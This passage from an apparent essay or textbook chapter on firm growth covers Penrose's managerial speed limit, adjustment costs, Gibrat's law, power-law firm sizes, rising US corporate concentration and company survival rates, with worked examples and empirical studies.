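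She answered it in a 1955 article, *Limits to the Growth and Size of Firms*, and more fully in her 1959 book, *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. She argued that a firm can grow only so fast at any given time, but that there is no size at which it has to stop. Kaldor and Lucas had each treated the manager as an input that a firm can't multiply. Penrose agreed that managers were scarce, but she thought a firm could produce more of them given enough time.

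### Why a firm can't just hire more managers

A firm can hire a talented manager from outside, but she has to work there to learn which suppliers deliver late and whom to trust in the accounts department. Penrose thought that managers also have to work together for a while before they can act as a team.

Only the experienced managers can teach her, and they are already busy running the firm and planning its expansion. Summarizing the book in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*, Mahoney notes that a firm needs its existing managers "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct" the new ones. So the number of experienced managers a firm has today limits how many newcomers it can absorb this year.

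The limit recedes as the firm grows because this year's newcomers gain experience and can help train next year's. Managers also spend less time planning a project once it is running. A new warehouse may occupy several managers in the year it opens and hardly any two years later, when the staff have settled into routines.

### A speed limit with no ceiling

Penrose didn't put her argument into equations, but a simple formula captures the main idea. Suppose a firm has M experienced managers, each with a share f of her time free, and that absorbing one newcomer takes a manager-years of their time. They have fM manager-years to spare, so they can absorb at most fM/a newcomers a year. The yearly growth rate of management therefore can't exceed

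f / a

If managers have a tenth of their time free and each new manager takes up half a year of an existing manager's time, management can grow by at most 20 percent a year. A firm with 10 managers can add two a year, and a firm with 1,000 can add 200. If the workforce grows in step with management, a firm that starts with 100 employees could reach Walmart's 2.1 million in about 55 years without exceeding the limit.

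Some of the newcomers only replace managers who leave. If a share q of managers leaves each year, the limit falls to f/a − q. With q at 10 percent, the firm could grow by only 10 percent a year and would need about 104 years to reach Walmart's size.

The limit also depends on what the firm is adding. Another shop just like the last might need only a quarter of a manager-year per newcomer, which would allow growth of 40 percent. Entering an unfamiliar industry might need a whole manager-year, which would allow 10 percent. (If a firm could copy an AI worker with its experience intact, a might be close to zero.)

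The formula puts no ceiling on a firm's size because it assumes that f and a are the same in small and large firms. If managers in larger firms spent more of their time on coordination, f would fall as the firm grew. For example, if f started at 10 percent in a firm with 100 managers and fell by one percentage point each time the firm doubled, the growth limit would fall from 20 percent to 10 percent at 3,200 managers, and to zero at about 100,000, where the firm could grow no further.

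Penrose expected firms to avoid this by changing how they were organised. Lazonick (2020), in *Is the Most Unproductive Firm the Foundation of the Most Efficient Economy?*, argues that the multidivisional firm avoided it by giving control of growth to career executives who knew the company's technologies and markets well. He adds that this worked only if the divisions' businesses were related.

### What happens if a firm grows too fast

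A firm can exceed the limit for a while. For example, two firms might each have 100 experienced managers who together can spare 10 manager-years in the first year, with each newcomer again needing half a manager-year of training. One, the patient firm, hires 20 people that year and trains them all. In the second year it has 120 experienced managers, so it can train another 24 and ends with 144.

The impatient firm hires 40 people at once, growing by 40 percent. They need 20 manager-years of training, but only 10 are available, so at the end of the first year they are all half-trained. Finishing their training takes up all the managers' spare time in the second year, so the firm can't hire anyone that year. It ends the second year with 140 experienced managers, four fewer than the patient firm.

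It could instead take the missing 10 manager-years from running the business, but the business would then probably run noticeably worse for its customers. Fast growth in one period lowers growth or efficiency in the next, a trade-off economists call the Penrose effect.

### Spare resources push firms to expand

Penrose also explained why firms want to keep growing. Most resources come in indivisible units, so a firm usually has more of something than it needs. Suppose a bottling plant uses a machine that fills 1,000 bottles an hour and another that labels 1,500. With one of each, the labeller is idle a third of the time. The smallest output that keeps every machine busy is 3,000 bottles an hour, from three fillers and two labellers. If the plant adds a packing machine that handles 4,000 an hour, that minimum rises to 12,000.

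Real firms have far more than three kinds of resource and keep learning new uses for them, so they are unlikely ever to reach an output at which every resource is fully used. When a firm expands to use one spare resource, it tends to acquire others that also come only in whole units.

During the Second World War, Hercules developed a cellulose gum to replace a lubricant it could no longer get. Its managers were sure the gum had other uses but didn't know what they were. According to Langlois, they advertised in the trade press, challenging potential customers to think of some, and many kinds of companies were soon buying it.

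Managers become a spare resource when they finish a project. Much of what they know is useful only inside their own firm, so the firm can't easily rent them out. It gains more by finding them something new to run. Managers therefore both limit growth and give the firm a reason to grow, which is why Penrose's firm, unlike Coase's, never settles at a best size.

### From a limit to a cost

Later economists mostly used Penrose's limit on growth and not the rest of her work. Langlois notes that Robin Marris and others used the limit in the 1960s in theories about managers who pursue their own aims rather than the shareholders'. Hirofumi Uzawa then built it into a mathematical model of investment. In such models, a firm can grow at any rate, but each increase in that rate costs more than the last. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost.

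Suppose that each $100 of a firm's assets earns $14 a year and that investors want a return of 10 percent. Growing at a rate g costs, for each $100 of assets,

100 × (g + 6.25g²)

The first term is the spending on new assets, and the second is the adjustment cost, such as the mistakes and lost time from training newcomers. The owners receive what is left of the $14. If the firm grows at the same rate forever, its value is that payment divided by (0.10 − g).

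| Growth per year | Cost of growth | Paid to owners | Value per $100 of assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $0 | $14 | $140 |
| 2% | $2.25 | $11.75 | $147 |
| 4% | $5 | $9 | $150 |
| 6% | $8.25 | $5.75 | $144 |
| 8% | $12 | $2 | $100 |

The best growth rate is 4 percent, whatever the firm's size. Without the adjustment cost, every new $100 of assets would earn $14 for investors who want only $10, so the firm should expand as fast as it can. Doubling the adjustment cost would lower the best rate to about 1.8 percent. Managers who care more about growth than about shareholders might choose 6 percent, which would cost the owners only $6 per $100 of assets.

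This version loses part of Penrose's argument. The firm in the table grows at a steady 4 percent, so it never has a fast year followed by a slow one. The adjustment cost could also come from something other than management, such as installing machines, so data that fit the curve don't show that managers are the bottleneck. In 1980 the economist Martin Slater brought managers back into the theory with a model in which their time goes either to keeping production going or to training the people who will later run a larger firm.

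### Plants in Massachusetts

One test of Penrose's theory is whether firms slow down after growing fast. In 1970 the economist T. Y. Shen compared the growth of about 4,000 manufacturing plants in Massachusetts over two successive periods. Plants that had grown faster in the first period tended to grow more slowly in the second, as the theory predicts.

The same pattern can appear even if management plays no part. Suppose a plant normally employs 100 people but has 110 at the second of three counts because of a rush order. It seems to grow by 10 percent and then shrink by 9 percent. If all plants varied in size randomly like this around a fixed level, the correlation between growth in one period and the next would be about −0.5. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A better test has to compare firms that have plenty of experienced managers with firms that don't.

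### Japanese firms in the United States

Danchi Tan and Joseph Mahoney tried to do this with Japanese manufacturers that set up or bought businesses in the United States. They first looked at where experienced managers are most needed. In *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005), they found that fast growth led to slower growth later in industries where know-how was hard to write down, business was highly global, or unions were strong. Strict union rules about who does which job may make it harder to rearrange work as a firm grows.

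Tan and Mahoney (2007) then looked at the supply of managers. In *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, they followed 118 investments, each made up of all the businesses that one Japanese parent owned in one American industry. They compared employment growth between the first and fourth years after entry with growth between the fourth and seventh. They expected parents that sent more expatriates (experienced staff from Japan) to avoid the Penrose effect, because the expatriates could train local recruits.

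Average growth fell from 186 percent in the first three years to 47 percent in the next three. But investments that grew faster in the first period had a weak tendency to grow faster in the second as well (a correlation of +0.17). A simple Penrose effect would produce a negative correlation.

The expected difference appeared when Tan and Mahoney took expatriates into account. Their estimates imply the following links between early and later growth.

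| Expatriates as a share of staff | Change in later growth for each extra 100 points of early growth |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 3 points lower |
| 10% (the average) | about 4 points higher |
| 24% | about 13 points higher |

Investments by long-established parents also sustained their growth better, perhaps because those parents had tested routines to pass on. Growth was harder to sustain in unpredictable markets, where newcomers may take longer to learn what works. The parent's earlier experience abroad made no clear difference.

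This is better evidence than Shen's, since there is no obvious reason for random variation in employment to depend on the number of expatriates. But parent firms may send more expatriates to businesses they expect to keep growing. The effect is also small. Later growth averaged 47 percent, and even with no expatriates, an investment that grew by an extra 100 points early on would grow only about 3 points less later.

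Age could also explain the fall in average growth. In a 2003 draft of their first paper, Tan and Mahoney noted that Japanese firms in general didn't keep up their early growth, and took this as a sign of the Penrose effect. But Blonigen and Tomlin, in *Size and Growth of Japanese Plants in the United States*, found that newer plants grew faster than older ones, and suggested that young plants are still learning about their market. They estimated that a three-year-old plant would grow by 30 percent over three years and a six-year-old plant by 20 percent. A slowdown after entry is therefore normal, whether or not managers are overstretched.

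### Counting and mixing managers

If a growing firm needs extra managers to train newcomers, its management should grow faster than the firm itself. *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited* (Gander, 2010) tested this with American occupational statistics for 2003 to 2006 and found strong support for it over the alternative that both grow at the same rate. In an earlier study, Gander found diminishing returns to managers in 1977–1980 but not in 1983–1986.

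Gander's later result doesn't clearly show whether a shortage of managers held any firm back, since firms that add managers faster than other staff can evidently find them. The result may even point to a limit on firms' size rather than on their speed of growth. If management grew by 6 percent a year and total staff by 5 percent, a firm with 5 managers per 100 employees would have about 13 per 100 after a century. But three years of data can't show whether such a trend would last, and firms may have just given more people the title of manager.

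The mix of managers seems to matter as well as the number. *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (Chen, Kang and Butler, 2018) studied listed manufacturers in Taiwan and found that the Penrose effect was more likely where top managers had similar education, professional backgrounds and lengths of service in the team. A team with both long-serving and recently appointed managers may find it easier to absorb newcomers, though varied teams may also spot more opportunities. Having a larger proportion of executives in charge of particular functions seemed to weaken the effect.

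Law firms give more direct evidence on overstretched managers. In 2005, Yasemin Kor and Huseyin Leblebici studied large American law firms that expanded into new cities and new areas of law between 1995 and 1999. This expansion was profitable on average, but firms that expanded a lot while each partner already had many junior lawyers to supervise earned significantly less profit per partner. This fits Penrose's claim that a firm becomes less efficient when it grows faster than its people can gain experience. The result doesn't depend on comparing growth in two periods, so regression to the mean is less of a worry. But the firms chose their own strategies, and those that overstretched their partners may have been badly run in other ways.

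### Money and customers

A shortage of money can produce a speed limit much like Penrose's. A firm that has $100 million of assets, keeps $10 million of profit a year and can't borrow can add at most 10 percent to its assets in a year. That percentage limit is also the same for a small firm as for a large one, so we can't tell from a steady growth rate whether money or managers are scarce. Penrose thought good managers with a sound plan could usually persuade someone to finance it. This seems more plausible for a large listed company than for a small family business.

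Growth may also slow because customers have bought what they want. Penrose replied, much as Coase had, that an enterprising firm can find something else to sell. This did not satisfy the Oxford economist P. W. S. Andrews, who complained in 1961 that a theory of how firms grow should include their economic environment (quoted in Pitelis, 2009, *Edith Penrose’s ‘The Theory of the Growth of the Firm’*). Andrews had a point, because a limit inside the firm matters only if the firm reaches it before it runs out of opportunities.

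Tan and Mahoney checked for both explanations in their 2007 paper. Neither the parent's working capital nor the growth of the American industry had a clear effect on affiliates' later growth. This is weak evidence against a role for demand, because the estimate for industry growth is very imprecise. In one model, it is compatible both with no effect and with affiliates growing exactly in line with their industries.

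Franchising raises the same difficulty. Tan and Mahoney cite two studies from the 1990s in which American firms that franchised grew faster than firms that opened their own outlets. A franchisee runs the new outlet, which saves the parent's managers time. But franchisees usually put in their own money, so franchising relieves a shortage of finance as well as of managers.

### Buying a team that already works together

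A firm can also grow by buying another company, whose managers already know their business and each other. Suppose a firm with 10 manager-years to spare buys a company with 50 managers. Training 50 recruits would take 25 manager-years, but the purchase might take 5 if the buyer only has to connect the two head offices. The firm could then grow by 50 percent and still have 5 manager-years left over.

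Penrose pointed out that acquisitions don't remove the limit, because someone still has to work out how the parent and its new subsidiary will fit together. The more closely the parent wants to combine them, the more of its managers' time this takes. In 2009 Tan found that when Japanese firms had to work closely with their businesses in the United States, the ones they had bought grew more slowly than the ones they had built from scratch. A parent can therefore buy companies faster if it leaves them alone, but it then gives up many of the gains from owning them.

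Lazonick sees the American conglomerates of the 1960s as a warning. They bought companies in unrelated industries, believing that a good manager could manage anything, and many of them broke up in the 1970s and 1980s because nobody could manage the combined businesses.

Larger samples give mixed evidence on whether acquisitions help firms grow afterwards. Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues (2011), in *Organic and Acquisitive Growth*, found that past organic growth, meaning growth without acquisitions, held back later organic growth, while past acquisitions helped it. Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose’s Theory*, repeated the study with 128,368 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2016. They also found that past organic growth held back later organic growth, but in their sample acquisitions reduced organic growth at first and raised it only later,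 especially if the two businesses complemented each other. One would expect this delay if managers need time to absorb a purchase before they can use what came with it.

Acquisitions also make it harder to see how fast large firms can grow by themselves. McKelvie, Wiklund and Davidsson (2006), in *A Resource-Based View on Organic and Acquired Growth*, found that large firms that counted as fast-growing by total employment were shrinking once acquisitions were excluded. Their managers may have been too busy with acquisitions to do anything else, or they may have cut duplicate jobs after each one. The firms may also have run out of ways to expand on their own, in which case their rapid total growth could hide a limit on their organic growth.

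## Gibrat's law and the distribution of firm sizes

Penrose's limit on growth can be the same percentage for large firms as for small ones. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that the percentage growth firms actually achieve doesn't depend on their size either. In the strict version of Gibrat's law, this applies to the whole range of outcomes as well as the average, so a firm of 10 people is as likely as a firm of 10,000 to grow by a fifth, or to shrink by half. *Scaling behavior in economics* explains that Gibrat also assumed that a firm's growth in one year is unrelated to its growth in the next, and that firms don't affect each other.

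Gibrat's law would fail if firms had a common maximum size, because firms near that size would have to grow more slowly than smaller ones.

### Giants from luck alone

Let S(t) be a firm's size after t years, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the yearly changes in the logarithm of its size. Then

ln S(t) = ln S(0) + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ

If the yearly changes are independent and each has variance s², their variances add up. Among firms that start at the same size,

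variance of ln S(t) = s²t

Under Gibrat's law, the logarithm of a firm's size is the sum of many independent changes, so it tends towards a bell curve, which makes size itself lognormal. This distribution is lopsided because a firm of 80 people that doubles three times gains 560 people, while one that halves three times loses only 70.

Suppose a million equally well-run firms start with 10 employees each. Every year the log of each firm's size changes by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, so growing by 22 percent or shrinking by 18 percent is fairly ordinary. For simplicity, no firm closes, and a size below one represents a part-time business.

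| Years | Standard deviation of log size | One firm in 1,000 is larger than | Share of workers in the largest 1% of firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.0 | 220 | 9% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 790 | 18% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4,800 | 37% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 62,500 | 69% |

After a century the median firm still has 10 employees, but the largest probably has more than 100,000. The biggest firms were only lucky, so studying them to learn how to succeed would be a waste of time.

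Under Gibrat's law alone, the spread of firm sizes never stops growing. Gabaix (2008), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, points out that the model has no steady state, so something has to be added to keep the distribution stable. The opening and closing of firms can do this.

### How entry and exit produce a power law

Suppose every new firm starts with x₀ employees and grows at a steady rate g for as long as it survives. Each firm has the same risk d of closing in any year, whatever its size, and a new firm replaces each one that closes. The share of firms older than a years is then

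e^(−da)

A firm reaches size x at the age of ln(x/x₀)/g. Putting that age into the formula gives the share of firms larger than x:

(x/x₀)^(−d/g)

This is a power law, and economists usually call d/g its exponent, leaving out the minus sign. If d and g are both 5 percent and firms start with 10 employees, one firm in 10 has more than 100 employees, one in 100 has more than 1,000 and one in 1,000 has more than 10,000. This is Zipf's law, a power law with an exponent of about 1. If d, the risk of closing, were 10 percent instead, only one firm in a million would have more than 10,000 employees.

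In this version the giants are simply the oldest firms, and it takes 138 years to reach 10,000 employees. Amazon obviously didn't take that long. Adding random growth makes the model more realistic. If g is now average growth and v is the standard deviation of yearly growth, Gabaix's equation for the exponent ζ is

gζ + (v²/2)ζ(ζ − 1) = d

If the average firm grows 4 percent a year (g) and 6 percent of firms close each year (d), the exponent of the size distribution is 1.5 when growth has no randomness and 1.21 when its standard deviation (v) is 30 percent. A lower exponent means more very large firms. With the same d and v, the exponent would be about 1.76 even if the average firm didn't grow at all, and a few firms would still become very large.

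An exponent close to 1 might seem to require a coincidence between growth and closure rates, but it doesn't. Let m be the average size of a firm, and suppose that total employment is constant. For each firm in the economy, growth adds gm jobs a year, closures remove dm and new firms add dx₀. These have to cancel out, so

d/g = 1 / (1 − x₀/m)

If new firms start at a tenth of the average size, the exponent is 1.11, and if they start at a hundredth, it is 1.01. An exponent near 1 can therefore mean only that new firms are small compared with the average. It can't be exactly 1 in this model, because the average size would then be infinite. *Firm Entry and Exit with Unbounded Productivity* (2019) proves the same for a competitive economy in a steady state.

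The number and starting size of new firms may also grow. According to *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010), the exponent is 1 if those two growth rates add up to the growth rate of existing firms minus their risk of closing.

Herbert Simon and Charles Bonini applied this approach to firms in 1958 and found that Gibrat's law held for the 500 largest American industrial corporations. Their model could produce either a lognormal distribution or a power law, as Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018) explain in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*. In Simon's 1955 model, the power law's exponent is 1/(1 − π), where π is newcomers' share of all growth. If π is 10 percent, the exponent is again 1.11.

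### Counting every firm

For decades, researchers mostly had data on large companies. *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) used a census tabulation of the 4.8 million American firms that had employees in 1997. An earlier study had relied on listed companies, which averaged 4,605 employees each and so were not representative of American firms as a whole.

Axtell sorted the firms into classes, each about three times as wide as the one before, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the counts. The exponent was 1.008, with a standard error of 0.040. Measuring size by revenue gave 1.039. Adding 15.5 million businesses with no employees, mostly self-employed people, gave 0.963.

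A nearly perfect straight line on a logarithmic graph can hide fairly large errors. The table below compares totals of Axtell's counts with those an exact Zipf's law would predict from the first row.

| Employees | Firms in 1997 | Predicted by Zipf's law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 122 or more | 75,824 | |
| 1,094 or more | 7,408 | 8,456 |
| 9,842 or more | 842 | 940 |
| 88,574 or more | 54 | 104 |

Zipf's law fits firm sizes well up to about 10,000 employees, except among the smallest firms. It predicts more firms with one employee than with two to four, but the census counted 1.0 million with one and 1.6 million with two to four. There were also only about half as many very large firms as the law predicts.

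Kondo and colleagues used records of individual firms from five census years between 1982 and 2012, and rejected an exact Zipf's law. They fitted the curve that made the data most likely, which gave every firm equal weight, whereas Axtell's regression gave a class of six firms the same weight as a class of 1.6 million. The disagreement comes from the method rather than the data, because when Kondo and colleagues ran Axtell's regression on their own data, they got an exponent of 1.057, almost the same as the 1.059 in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, the version he published in *Science*.

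If firm sizes followed a true power law, the exponent would be the same whichever small firms one left out. Instead it moved around.

| Smallest firm included, 1997 | Best-fitting exponent |
| --- | --- |
| 2 employees | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.23 |

A lognormal curve fitted better than a power law for the whole population of firms and for most parts of the upper tail, but it greatly underestimates the largest firms' share of employment. Firms with at least 10,000 employees had 24.7 percent of American employment in 1997. The best-fitting lognormal curve predicts 0.2 percent, while a power law with Axtell's published exponent predicts 36.6 percent. The distribution of a lognormal variable multiplied by a power-law variable fits better overall, but still predicts only 15.6 percent.

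Work on other countries is similarly mixed. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) cites support for the law from several countries and measures of size, but notes that a lognormal sometimes fits better. Which curve fits best matters little here, because they all have a very long tail and Zipf's law is a decent approximation over a wide range of sizes.

### Do large firms grow more slowly?

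The size distribution is only indirect evidence for Gibrat's law. Researchers test the law directly by comparing the growth of small and large firms, and the result depends on how they count firms that close. Suppose 10 percent of small firms close each year and the survivors grow by 15 percent, while 2 percent of large firms close and the survivors grow by 5.6 percent. Among survivors, small firms grow much faster. But if a closure counts as growth of −100 percent, both groups grow by 3.5 percent and the law holds.

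Including firms that closed doesn't always make Gibrat's law hold. The economist Edwin Mansfield tested the law with and without them in 1962, using data on American steel, oil refining and tyre firms. According to Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik's *Gibrat's Law*, he rejected it in 7 of 10 cases when he included closures, and in 4 of 10 when he compared the growth rates of survivors.

Better data in the 1980s showed more clearly where Gibrat's law fails. *Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth* (Evans, 1987) found that growth fell with both age and size among about 20,000 American manufacturers between 1976 and 1982. Evans's second paper that year, *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age*, found that growth fell with size in 89 of 100 industries. The departures from Gibrat's law were largest among small firms. Slow-growing firms are more likely to disappear from the data,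 but Evans adjusted for this, so it doesn't explain the results.

Regression to the mean is another possible explanation, since a firm that is unusually small this year will tend to grow back toward its usual size. Hall (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Size and Firm Growth*, found little sign of this in listed American manufacturers. Most yearly changes in employment were permanent, and there was almost no measurement error. She weakly rejected Gibrat's law for the smaller firms in her sample and accepted it for the larger ones. Growth in one year was largely unrelated to growth in the next, which is hard to reconcile with the Penrose effect, though perhaps most listed firms were growing well below their limit.

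The relation between size and growth also depends on how many plants a firm owns. Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson (1989), in *The Growth and Failure of U.S. Manufacturing Plants*, followed more than 200,000 plants that opened between 1967 and 1977. Larger plants were less likely to close, but grew more slowly if they survived. Combining the two effects, expected growth fell with size for plants whose owner had no others, and rose with size for plants whose owner had several. A firm with several plants may be better able to supply a promising one with money and managers, though the result doesn't establish this.

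Santarelli and colleagues count Sutton's *Gibrat's Legacy* (1997) among three influential surveys that concluded against the law. Their own survey of about 60 papers is less negative. They found that the law is neither generally valid nor systematically rejected, and that it fits best among the largest firms and in some service industries. In one Italian study, it held for firms with more than 45 employees.

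Newer evidence also supports Gibrat's law. *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?* found that growth didn't depend on size among European firms with at least 150 employees. *Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth* (2026) reports that in American census data, expanding firms add jobs at about 10 percent a year and contracting firms cut them at about the same rate, regardless of firm size.

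Gibrat's law therefore fails mainly because small, young firms grow faster than it predicts. If size became a serious burden for all firms at, say, 5,000 employees, small firms should instead grow at the predicted rate and large ones more slowly. The shortage of firms above 88,000 employees in Axtell's table might mean that size somewhat slows the growth of the very largest firms. But it could also mean that few firms had existed long enough to get that large, or that antitrust authorities had blocked some mergers.

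### Large firms are steadier, but not by much

The strict version of Gibrat's law has a different problem, which is that large firms have steadier growth than small ones. In 1996 Michael Stanley and colleagues found that among listed American companies, the standard deviation of growth falls with size S roughly as

S^(−0.2)

A firm 10,000 times larger than another therefore has growth about a sixth as volatile. Under the strict version of the law, the two would be equally volatile. If the large firm were a collection of 10,000 independent small ones, their good and bad luck would mostly cancel out, and its growth would be only a hundredth as volatile. Simon's model also predicts this, and Gabaix counts it as one of the model's main faults.

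A large firm is riskier than many small firms with the same total size. *The Size Variance Relationship of Business Firm Growth Rates* (2009) shows that this can be true even if the large firm's products succeed or fail independently. One reason is that most of its sales may come from a few products. If a firm has 100 independent products of equal size, its total sales are a tenth as volatile as the sales of one product. But if one product makes half of the sales, the total is about half as volatile as that product's sales, even though the firm has 99 others.

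Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud tested this explanation on listed American companies in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) and found that it doesn't fully work. It predicts more highly volatile firms than there are. It also predicts that a large firm's growth, adjusted for its volatility, should follow a bell curve, but extreme years are too common for that. They concluded that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of what drives firms' growth. Another possibility is that a large firm's units rise and fall together because the same people at the top make decisions for all of them.

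These results partly support and partly weaken the idea that the largest firms are just lucky. According to *Theory of Zipf's Law and of General Power Law Distributions* (2008), random growth can account for these firms, provided that their volatility in percentage terms doesn't fall much as they get larger. It does fall, so luck should produce fewer giants than in the million-firm example above. However, Moran and colleagues found that it falls more slowly among the very largest companies, and that extreme changes are far more common than a bell curve predicts. In their data, about one company in 1,000 saw its sales rise or fall by a factor of more than 150 in a year, though mergers and break-ups may account for some of these changes. Axtell also found, in *Firm Sizes* (2006), that standard random-growth models produce fluctuations quite unlike those of real firms. The models can reproduce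 the distribution of firm sizes without accurately describing how individual firms grew.

### No typical size

The 1997 census figures that Kondo and colleagues quote show workers spread across firms of very different sizes. If all firms had roughly the same best size, most workers would be in firms near that size. Each row covers a range of firm sizes, with the upper end about double the lower end.

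| Employees | Share of all employment |
| --- | --- |
| 5 to 9 | 6.5% |
| 10 to 19 | 7.7% |
| 50 to 99 | 7.5% |
| 250 to 499 | 5.5% |
| 500 to 999 | 5.1% |
| 2,500 to 4,999 | 5.4% |
| 5,000 to 9,999 | 5.5% |

An American worker was almost as likely to be in a firm of 5,000 to 9,999 people as in a firm of five to nine. Under an exact Zipf's law, the two would be equally likely. Firm sizes are also very unequal in Britain. In 2024, firms with more than 250 employees accounted for 0.4 percent of firms and 52.4 percent of employment, according to official data in *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024).

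This is good evidence against a best size that most firms share, and it fits the flat-bottomed cost curve much better than the textbook U-shaped one. Different best sizes across industries, such as 10 workers for cafés and 10,000 for carmakers, would also spread workers out, but it would be quite a coincidence if hundreds of them added up to such an even distribution. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) notes that the pattern also persists in countries with very different institutions.

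The same figures are compatible with each firm having its own limit. In the earlier example of Lucas's theory, a firm's size rises with the fifth power of its manager's talent. Suppose that talent follows a power law with an exponent of 5. One manager in 32 then has at least twice the minimum talent. Since 2⁵ is 32, one firm in 32 is at least 32 times the minimum size, which matches Zipf's law. Yet every firm in this economy has stopped at its best size.

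A snapshot of firm sizes therefore can't show whether luck determined those sizes or every firm has reached its own ceiling. Growth data help a bit more. In Lucas's model, a firm with the same manager changes size only if something else changes, such as wages or the amount of capital. Real firms seem to change size too much and too often for managers' talent alone to explain. But each firm's ceiling could move with its products, technology and competitors. A firm that is always at its ceiling would then grow and shrink almost at random, and Gibrat's law might still hold.

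### A century of rising concentration

Large firms' share of the United States economy has risen for about a century. If a fixed limit constrained their size, their share should have fallen as the economy grew. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) collected tax statistics on American corporations from 1918 to 2018. Between 1931 and 2018, the share of corporate assets held by the largest 1 percent rose from 70 to 97 percent, and the share held by the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. The top 1 percent's share of sales rose from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018.

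The increase came at different times in different industries.

| Share of assets held by the largest 1% | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |

The top 1 percent of corporations is a large group, so these figures don't mean that the economy is close to having one giant firm. The group grew from about 4,600 companies in 1930, when there were 463,000 corporations, to about 58,000 in 2010, when there were 5.8 million. Adding many tiny companies could by itself raise the top 1 percent's share, because it lets more medium-sized firms into that group. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by comparing the top 1 percent with the top 10 percent, and still found a rise. The 100 largest manufacturers also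 increased their share of manufacturing assets from about 20 percent in 1909 to over 50 percent in the 1970s. But studies of just the 20 or so largest companies in the whole economy tend to find weaker trends, so the advantage of being large seems to have grown, though perhaps not for the very largest firms.

One explanation for rising concentration is that technology has made economies of scale more important. In a 2021 version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose most where and when industries invested heavily in research and information technology. In another version, they found that output grew faster in industries with larger increases in concentration. We would expect slower growth in those industries if large firms were mainly restricting supply to raise prices. This evidence isn't conclusive, since strong demand could lead an industry both to grow and to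 invest in research.

Another explanation for rising concentration is that governments allowed too many mergers. Critics usually date weaker antitrust enforcement in the United States to around 1980, which fits the rise in services and trade but not the earlier rise in manufacturing. Corporate profits as a share of sales also show no long-run trend, although they should have risen if growing market power were the main cause. But Kwon and colleagues don't measure market power directly, and they point out that concentration can rise nationally while local markets become more competitive, such as when a chain opens a store in a town that had only one.

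Other economists blame low interest rates, which may help leading firms more than their rivals, or slower population growth, which may reduce the supply of new firms. The second idea follows from the power-law model. If the number of new firms grows at rate n per year, the exponent becomes (d + n)/g. With d at 4.5 percent and g at 5 percent, a fall in n from 2 percent to 1 percent lowers the exponent from 1.3 to 1.1, and firms 1,000 times their starting size become four times as common. But American labour-force growth slowed mostly after the 1970s, so the slowdown also came too late to explain what happened in manufacturing.

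Luck could also have contributed. In the example with a million identical firms, the largest 1 percent doubled their share of workers between the 50th year and the 100th, though none had any advantage. But luck alone doesn't easily explain why concentration rose in manufacturing first and in services later, or why it rose along with spending on research. Economies of scale seem to me the most plausible main cause over the whole century, and weaker antitrust enforcement may have contributed since about 1980.

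## How often firms die, and of what

A firm can benefit from its size or luck only while it exists. About half of new American businesses close within five years. Companies listed on a stock exchange last longer, but half disappear within about a decade.

### Measuring a lifespan

The survival function, S(t), is the share of a group of firms still alive t years after they started. It depends on their hazard rate. If this yearly risk of disappearing is the same at every age and equals λ, then

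S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the half-life, the time it takes for half of the group to disappear, is about 0.69/λ. With a hazard rate of 7 percent, half the firms are gone after 10 years and three-quarters after 20. A constant hazard also means that a firm's age says nothing about its prospects. One that has lasted 50 years is as likely to disappear next year as one that has lasted five.

Many of the firms in any study are still alive when it ends, so researchers know only how long those firms have lasted so far. Statisticians call such lifespans right-censored, and leaving them out makes firms look more fragile than they are. Suppose one firm closes after 4 years, another closes after 8, and a third is still open after 18, when the study ends. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of deaths divided by the total years lived. With all three firms, that is 2 deaths in 30 years,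 or about 7 percent a year. Without the survivor, it is 2 deaths in 12 years, or about 17 percent a year.

### Listed companies

Estimates of how long companies last depend heavily on whether they include the survivors. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in Compustat, a financial database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Using only the companies that died within the period, they estimated a half-life of about 7 years. When they included the survivors, the estimated hazard rate fell from 0.099 to 0.058 and the half-life rose to almost 12 years. Two methods that don't assume a constant hazard rate gave half-lives of between 10 and 11 years.

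The hazard was roughly constant as companies aged, and it was similar across industries. Hamilton told the Santa Fe Institute (2015) that it makes no difference whether a company is "selling bananas, airplanes, or whatever". But fewer companies died in their first few years on the market than a constant hazard predicts, and more of them may reach a very old age.

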